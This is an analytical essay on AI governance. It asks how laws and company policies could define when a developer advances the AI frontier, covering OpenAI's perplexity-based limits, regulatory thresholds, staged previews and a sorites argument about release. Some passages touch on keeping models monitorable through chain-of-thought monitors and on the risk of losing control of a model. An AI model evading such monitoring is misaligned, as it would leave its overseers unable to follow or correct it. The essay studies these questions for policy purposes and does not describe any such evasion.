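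Pachocki lists four weaknesses himself, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes at length:

- Developers train on different data and use different test sets, so their scores aren't directly comparable. He believes they could find a way to compare base models if they agreed to be open.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress after pre-training. Chain-of-thought reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
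- Nobody knows the lowest possible value, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller gains in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

Even on the same text, different developers' perplexity scores may not be comparable, because their models can split the text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a line of code into four tokens and gives each a probability of one half, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each one quarter. Both give the whole line a probability of one sixteenth, so they predict it equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 2 and the second a perplexity of 4. Scoring per character instead of per token would fix this.

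The choice of text is harder to fix. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI's figures come from held-out parts of its internal codebase. A rival can't run its own model on that code unless OpenAI shares it, and OpenAI's models may have an advantage on code written in OpenAI's house style. A neutral body could keep a secret test set for all developers' models, but it would have to ensure that no developer had trained on the text.

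PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks the scores aren't directly comparable, and that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score doesn't prove accuracy. A model can predict text well and still make false statements, but the second objection matters less here because the proposal uses perplexity as a sign of general ability, not truthfulness.

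On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in a post on OpenAI's website. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted developers to use it alongside other evaluations. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and said these could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Moving past each capability threshold would also require proof that safeguards are sufficient. For the first threshold, the proof should show that models are monitorable, meaning that people can still follow what they are doing.

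Neither text specifies the stage at which a developer would have crossed a limit. On its face, a limit on perplexity applies to training, since the score falls as training proceeds and a developer can measure it at any checkpoint. The developer would have to stop the run when the score reached the limit. But Pachocki also wants developers to test one another's safety arguments "before first use", that is, before internal use begins.

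Pachocki's proposal doesn't restrict any company yet, and the level of the limit is missing too, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. His example of a sufficient milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that he didn't specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it. Constantin found that Altman and Brockman's post has the same gaps and also doesn't specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

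Publishing the scores may have helped rivals a little. Pachocki accepted that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

### The thresholds side by side

"Risk" in the table means that a rule exists to manage danger, and "pace" that it exists to slow the frontier.

| Instrument | Aim | Stage that triggers duties | Key definition | Gap |
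|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk | First supply in the EU; perhaps internal use | "Putting into service" includes "own use", but only of systems | Internal use remains unsettled |
| EU code of practice | Risk | Tests during development; full report before placing on the market | Follows the Act's terms | Voluntary; the report may follow months of internal use |
| California, SB 53 | Risk | Deployment, with separate duties for internal use | Deploying means third-party access, except mainly to develop or evaluate the model | No limit on capability or speed |
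| New York, RAISE Act | Risk | Much as in California | An earlier bill counted the developer's own use as deployment | Much as in California |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Risk | Deployment at High; development at Critical | Levels of dangerous capability | A leading model without the listed dangers |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Risk | External launch; some large-scale internal use | Critical capability levels | Google judges what is large-scale |
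| Anthropic's scaling policy | Risk | Capability and risk thresholds, with no automatic pause | Voluntary framework | Anthropic can revise it |
| Amodei's November principles | Both | Training, internal use and AI research | A wait of 60 to 90 days; capability thresholds | No fixed thresholds yet |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Pace | Use of a new model to improve successors | "New frontier model" | Staff keep using the previous model |
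| Anthropic's training delay | Both | Start of pre-training | At least six weeks | Covers one model |
| OpenAI's perplexity limits | Both | Apparently training | Log-perplexity and other evaluations | No level or verifier; misses gains from reasoning |

### Why a threshold may suit one aim and not the other

A model can be dangerous without being more capable than other models, so a rule aimed at danger or at capability leads can miss the other. A rule against raising the best existing capability would not apply to GLM-5.3, which has strong cyber skills and which anyone can download, because closed models are more capable. An unreleased model that writes new mathematics may raise the best existing capability a great deal without coming near a threshold for biological weapons.

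When classifiers stop Fable from answering dangerous requests, a rule meant to limit risk can reasonably let Anthropic sell the model. But the classifiers do little to slow what Anthropic's own researchers do with the same weights.

The best stage for a rule to take effect depends on its aim. A law against misuse by customers can sensibly start at third-party access, as California's definition of deployment does, because customers can't misuse a model before they have access to it. That is too late for a rule meant to slow the developer's own research, because the model may already have been helping to build its successor for weeks. A rule that starts at internal use would cover that research, and would also suit the risk of losing control of a model, which doesn't depend on customers. But a pacing rule that applied only to internal research would do nothing to limit imitation by rivals after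 a launch.

A common ceiling such as OpenAI's would cap the best existing capability but let other developers catch up. A company at a log-perplexity of 0.9, for example, could train as fast as it liked until it reached the limit, while the leader waited there. Letting more companies reach the ceiling may even make risk harder to manage, since each of them needs adequate security. A waiting period applies to each new frontier model and would slow followers as well, although less in total.

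The clearest difference is in what ends the restraint. A 60-day wait ends after 60 days whether or not the model is safe, so it needs a separate safety test. Under OpenAI's threshold, the restraint ends when developers can monitor their models well enough, so there would be no delay if they could already do that. Pachocki expects AI to help with monitoring research, but thinks the research is unlikely to keep up with the fastest possible progress in pre-training. If he is right, a limit written to manage risk would also slow the frontier for as long as monitoring research lagged behind.

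## Can a definition of restraint draw a principled line?

Existing laws and policies start to apply at different stages, partly because their drafters had different concerns. Anyone drafting a new promise or rule still has to say which acts count as advancing the frontier. A common doubt is that any such wording must be arbitrary, because developers usually widen access to a model gradually.

### What a good line has to do

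In *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2021), the law professor Kolber imagines a hundred women standing in order of height. Somebody has to mark where the tall ones begin without knowing what the mark is for. Reaching a high shelf and playing professional basketball would call for different marks, so without a purpose there is no good place to put one. Kolber thinks courts often draw lines this way.

A line for frontier models should therefore depend on the effect its drafters care about, whether that is the best capability in existence, the best that outsiders can use, or the speed of other developers. Outsiders should also be able to see when a developer crosses it, which is much easier after a launch. Stix and colleagues point out that the public learns what a model can do at about the time it is deployed externally, while it is unclear whether companies assess their internal models in the same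 way.

The line should be hard to evade by renaming an activity and carrying on with it. It should also leave room for safety research and testing. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes staged release as a process in which auditors and expert red-teamers can get access to a model before the public does. Treating their access as a breach would remove one of the main reasons for releasing in stages.

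These criteria conflict, mainly because the effects that start earliest are the hardest to see from outside.

### Five places to draw the line

The ratings below are rough judgements, and the reasons follow the table.

| Line | Follows the effects | Visible to outsiders | Hard to relabel | Room for research and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start or end of training | Comes before nearly all of them | Poorly | Poorly | Little |
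| First internal use for AI research | The developer's own research | Poorly | Partly | Yes |
| First outside access of any kind | Weakly | Fairly well | Partly | None for outside testers |
| First use by outsiders for their own work | What outsiders can do | Fairly well | Fairly well, if products count | Yes |
| General availability | Only the widest access | Very well | Poorly | Yes |

A line at the start of training is the only one that blocks every way a model could advance the frontier, since a model that nobody trains can't help with research, attract investors or leak. But the developer would have to apply it before knowing how capable the model will be. A line at the end of training avoids that problem, but it has no clear date because developers keep retraining finished models. The first Claude is an awkward case for both lines, because Anthropic would have crossed them by training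 the model, even though it showed restraint by holding it back.

The easiest way to evade a line drawn at training is to improve an old model in small steps and call each one an update. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe a similar problem with disclosure rules. A company assesses an internal system in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company has reported nothing because it judged each change immaterial by its own criteria.

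A line drawn at first internal use for AI research would cover the effect with the best evidence, the faster pace that METR measured at Anthropic. Staff could still test the model or use it to sort email. However, a developer could bar its own researchers from using a model and sell it to every rival on the same day without crossing this line.

It is also hard to say when research use begins. California's and New York's laws both mention using a model "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper note that neither defines the phrase. It could refer to how long staff have used the model, how much they use it, or how far they rely on its output. Staff may go from experimenting with a model to relying on it every day without any single moment of deployment. A developer could also call research "evaluation". For example, it could run Anthropic's code speed-up test on its real training code and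 keep the faster code afterwards.

The step from no outsiders to one outsider is much easier to date. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, draws its line there by defining deployment as release or access "outside the custody of the developer". But the first outsider is usually a tester, so the line would discourage outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper observe that under the bill, a company could run a highly capable internal system for years without anyone detecting it, unless an employee reported it. A developer can also take in customers' problems and send back the model's answers without technically crossing the line, because the customers never get access to the model.

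If the line is instead outsiders' first use of the model for their own work, testers are exempt but the fifty-company preview is not. That fits what most people mean by "having" a model. But a developer would be in breach if a single hospital used its model to repair software, while another developer could have 30,000 agents doing research on an unreleased model and still comply. A developer could evade this line by calling its customers testers or by putting the model inside a product, as Anthropic did with Claude Security. The definition can address both by classifying people according to what they may do with the model and by counting work the model does for them through a product.

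If the line is drawn at general availability, the date is public and developers can still release a model in stages. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small, selected group of deployers, because the developer can then watch for problems and update or withdraw the hosted model with little disruption. If every preview counted as a breach, developers would have a reason to skip this step. However, about fifty organisations had Mythos Preview for at least nine weeks before the public could use a comparable model, and a line at general availability would not count that early access.

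It is also the easiest line to evade. A developer can leave a model in preview permanently, as Anthropic at first intended with Mythos Preview, or add vetted customers without limit. OpenAI began the preview of GPT-5.6 with 20 partners, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*. The partners were American, but The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* reports that their overseas employees could use the model too, so 20 partners may include a great many users. When it announced the preview, OpenAI said that government control over access should not become "the long-term default". That objection to the government's role doesn't commit OpenAI or anyone else to keeping previews short.

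A developer could also offer one model under two names, selling the version with more safeguards while saying that its frontier model remains unreleased. Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model, so a developer could do this under a rule based on product names but not under one based on weights.

Careful readers can disagree about what "release" means. The voluntary government review that President Trump set up in June comes before a model goes to trusted partners, according to the Reuters report in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* instead puts it before the model becomes publicly available. GPT-5.6 went to trusted partners 13 days before it became publicly available.

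### The argument from gradualness

Suppose a developer gives its model to one customer, and everyone agrees that this isn't a release. Adding a second customer seems too small a change to make it one, and so does adding a third. If no single customer ever makes the difference, a model with a hundred million customers still hasn't been released. The same reasoning works in reverse. A model with a hundred million customers has been released, and if removing one customer never changes that, a model with one customer has been released too. Any particular cutoff therefore looks arbitrary.

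This is a form of the sorites paradox, which gets its name from the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains aren't a heap either. An argument of this kind has to meet three conditions:

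- The cases lie in order on a scale that decides whether the word applies, such as the number of grains.
- Neighbouring cases differ so little that the word seems to apply to both or to neither.
- The word clearly applies at one end of the scale and clearly fails to apply at the other.

Most philosophers who study vagueness think the argument contains a mistake, but they disagree about what it is. On the epistemic view, a heap begins at an exact number of grains that people can't discover, so the claim that one grain never matters is false. Supervaluationists think people could make "heap" precise in many acceptable ways. In each, some grain makes the difference, but it's not always the same one. They also conclude that the general claim is false, although nobody can name the grain that refutes it.

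A developer could not use either theory to identify which customer turns its preview into a release. But both theories undermine the inference from "there is no sharp line" to "there is no real difference", which LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line* calls the line-drawing fallacy. Someone can be unsure whether a preview for fifty companies is a release and still be certain that a website with open sign-up is one.

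Lawmakers face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* applies the paradox to a rule against driving on bald tyres. A new tyre isn't bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald, so apparently nobody can break the rule. Legislators can avoid this by specifying a tread depth. For the same reason, they set numerical speed limits instead of banning "driving very fast".

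The exact number is then arbitrary, but the range it falls in need not be. A speed limit of 70 is hardly better than one of 69, but limits of 10 or 200 would defeat the purpose. Similarly, nobody matures overnight at eighteen, but setting the age of majority at 6 or 45 would be an obvious mistake. A defender of a restraint definition can make the same argument about a limit on previews.

### How far the reply works for frontier models

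Speed limits work because danger depends heavily on speed, which is easy to measure. The number of customers is a much worse guide to a model's effects, since one customer may be a hospital and another a rival developer. The sorites argument about customers therefore does not meet its first condition, and a numerical limit on customers would be a poor answer to it.

American securities law offers a better example. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Ralston Purina Co* (1953), a company had sold shares to its "key employees" without the registration required for public offerings. The court held that the sales weren't exempt, because nobody had shown that these employees had the kind of information that registration would have given them. Its test was whether the buyers needed the law's protection. According to the opinion on FindLaw, an offering can be public "whether to few or many", but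 the regulator may use a number to decide which cases to investigate. A rule for frontier models could likewise define release by what customers can do with a model, and have an inspector look at any preview with more than, say, a hundred organisations.

Some steps between training and general availability are also differences of kind, so they are too large for the sorites argument. One is giving the first outsider access, because until then only the developer can use the model. Another is open sign-up, which lets people become customers without the developer selecting them. A vetted list can grow from fifty customers to fifty thousand while the developer still selects each one.

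The best place for a line is a sharp step close to an effect that matters. First payment is as sharp as any step, but it doesn't change what a customer can do with the model. First use by outsiders for their own work comes closest to such an effect, because that is when the best capability they can use goes up.

Developers can blur even these steps. If Anthropic answered applications for Defense Access within a minute and accepted 99% of them, sign-up would effectively be open. A rule could treat any scheme that accepts more than 90% of applicants as open. As with a speed limit, the exact number would be arbitrary, but a cutoff near it would be reasonable.

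The reply doesn't settle which stage a definition should use. More than three months passed between the start of Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview and the public launch of Fable 5, and different routes to advancing the frontier opened during that time. It would be misleading to treat February and June as two points in the same justified region, like speed limits of 69 and 70 miles an hour. Which date is better depends on whether the drafters worry more about the developer's own research or about imitation.

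The analogy with law also fails for a voluntary promise. Traffic law contains vague rules as well as precise ones. Its ban on careless driving, for example, covers dangerous behaviour that no numerical limit could define. Such rules are workable because a court decides the borderline cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, legal systems need such authoritative decisions. When a company promises not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier, the company itself decides what is meaningful. Its promise therefore needs either more precise wording than a statute or an outside judge whom the company names in advance.

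### Alternatives to a single line

A rule could **restrict the routes by which a model advances the frontier**, whatever stage the model has reached. It might forbid a developer to use a new model to build a better one, or to sell it to rivals for that purpose. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small rule of this kind. Enforcing such a rule would require separating AI research from the rest of a developer's work, which is hard because an engineer who repairs a crashed computer may be rescuing a training run. But Anthropic has already sorted thousands of its own research tasks by type for its R&D Automation Index, and embedded evaluators could check such records for forbidden uses. They would miss some, though probably fewer than outsiders who see only product launches.

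Using several thresholds, with duties that rise at each, would make each threshold less important. Kolber calls a legal relationship "smooth" when a gradual change in conduct gradually changes the consequences, and "bumpy" when a tiny change can alter them drastically. If a rule imposes a 90-day wait only at general availability, a developer that disguises its launch as a preview avoids the whole wait. If the rule instead imposes 30 days each at first research use, first customer and open sign-up, the same trick avoids only 30 days. Three thresholds do give lawyers three definitions to exploit, but each successful evasion gains the developer less, and misplacing one threshold does less harm.

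It also helps if someone other than the developer decides which threshold applies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators run access tiers based on whether the user wants to learn, explore or carry out frontier work. It also proposes a safety limit on how the model operates. Under such a scheme, a company couldn't move a customer into an easier tier by calling the customer a tester.

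The policy that Gwern remembered, of releasing only second-best models, depends on what rivals already offer, so one reckless company can free everyone else from restraint by launching first. Matching that company's model doesn't further raise the best capability outsiders can use. But a second supplier of a strong model still gives distillers another source and puts more pressure on prices, so the rule does less to avoid speeding up other developers.

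Finally, a rule could **limit the gap between a developer's internal and public models**. At the average rate of progress, a limit of two points on Epoch AI's index would let a company's internal models stay about seven weeks ahead of its public ones. This would prevent the secret, widening lead that Stix and colleagues fear. But the quickest way to close the gap is to release the internal model, perhaps before it is safe. The developer could instead comply by suspending internal use, and the rule could require this whenever a model has failed its safety tests. Even then, a gap limit mostly controls secrecy, because a company advancing the frontier as fast as possible would still comply if it released every model on the day it finished training.

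### Two definitions and four test cases

Two definitions best meet the criteria. Both treat versions with the same weights as one model and apply only to a model stronger than any that outsiders can already use.

Under the own-work definition, a developer advances the frontier when an outsider first uses such a model for anything other than examining it. Use includes work the model does for a customer, whether through a product or by answering problems the customer sends in. Under the research definition, the developer advances the frontier when anyone inside or outside the company first uses such a model to build more capable AI. The research definition is a route rule, and it works only if someone can inspect the developer's records.

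| Test case | Own-work definition | Research definition |
|---|---|---|
| Model used only for safety research | No advance while it stays internal | Usually no advance; depends on where the results go |
| Government-only model | Advance at the first practical use | No advance unless someone uses it to build AI |
| Fifty-company preview | Advance when the first company starts work | Often an advance before the preview begins |
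| Public model with its strongest abilities blocked | Advance if the remaining abilities still lead | Depends mainly on what the developer's staff do with it |

The safety-research model is easy to judge under the own-work definition but harder to judge under the research definition. Suppose staff use it to find a better way of supervising strong models, as Anthropic's agents tried to do in April. If the method only helps people monitor existing models, the frontier hasn't advanced. But if the developer uses the method to train the next model, that model may become more capable as well as safer, so a strict reading would forbid some of the most useful safety work. It seems better to exempt research whose main purpose is safety, and let an outside evaluator decide doubtful cases so that the developer can't call all its research safety work.

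The definitions disagree most clearly about the government-only model. Say a developer gives its strongest model to one intelligence agency, which uses it to break into foreign computers, and the developer's staff never use it for research. The best capability available to an outsider has risen greatly, but AI development hasn't sped up. Someone worried about state power will prefer the own-work verdict. Either verdict would be hard to enforce, because the agency would probably keep the arrangement secret and only inspectors with security clearance could examine it.

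The own-work and research definitions differ mostly in the date they give for the fifty-company preview. Mythos Preview met the own-work definition when the first Glasswing partners began using it, some weeks before the April announcement. Anthropic's research teams were using the model by March, so it had also met the research definition by then if any of them were using it to build its successor. If Anthropic's staff had not used the model, a preview limited to defensive security would not have met the research definition.

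In the last case, the answer depends on which abilities the developer blocks. Fable 5 refused offensive cyber tasks but was about as good as Mythos at ordinary programming, so it counts as an advance under the own-work definition despite its safeguards. It would not count if the blocks had removed its whole lead. Under the research definition, blocks that apply only to customers matter less because they don't restrict the developer's own staff. Version 5.2 is harder to classify. It is no better than Opus 5.5, which was already on sale, at the AI research skills that Anthropic held back during training. But it is better at programming, which makes up much of the work of building the next model.
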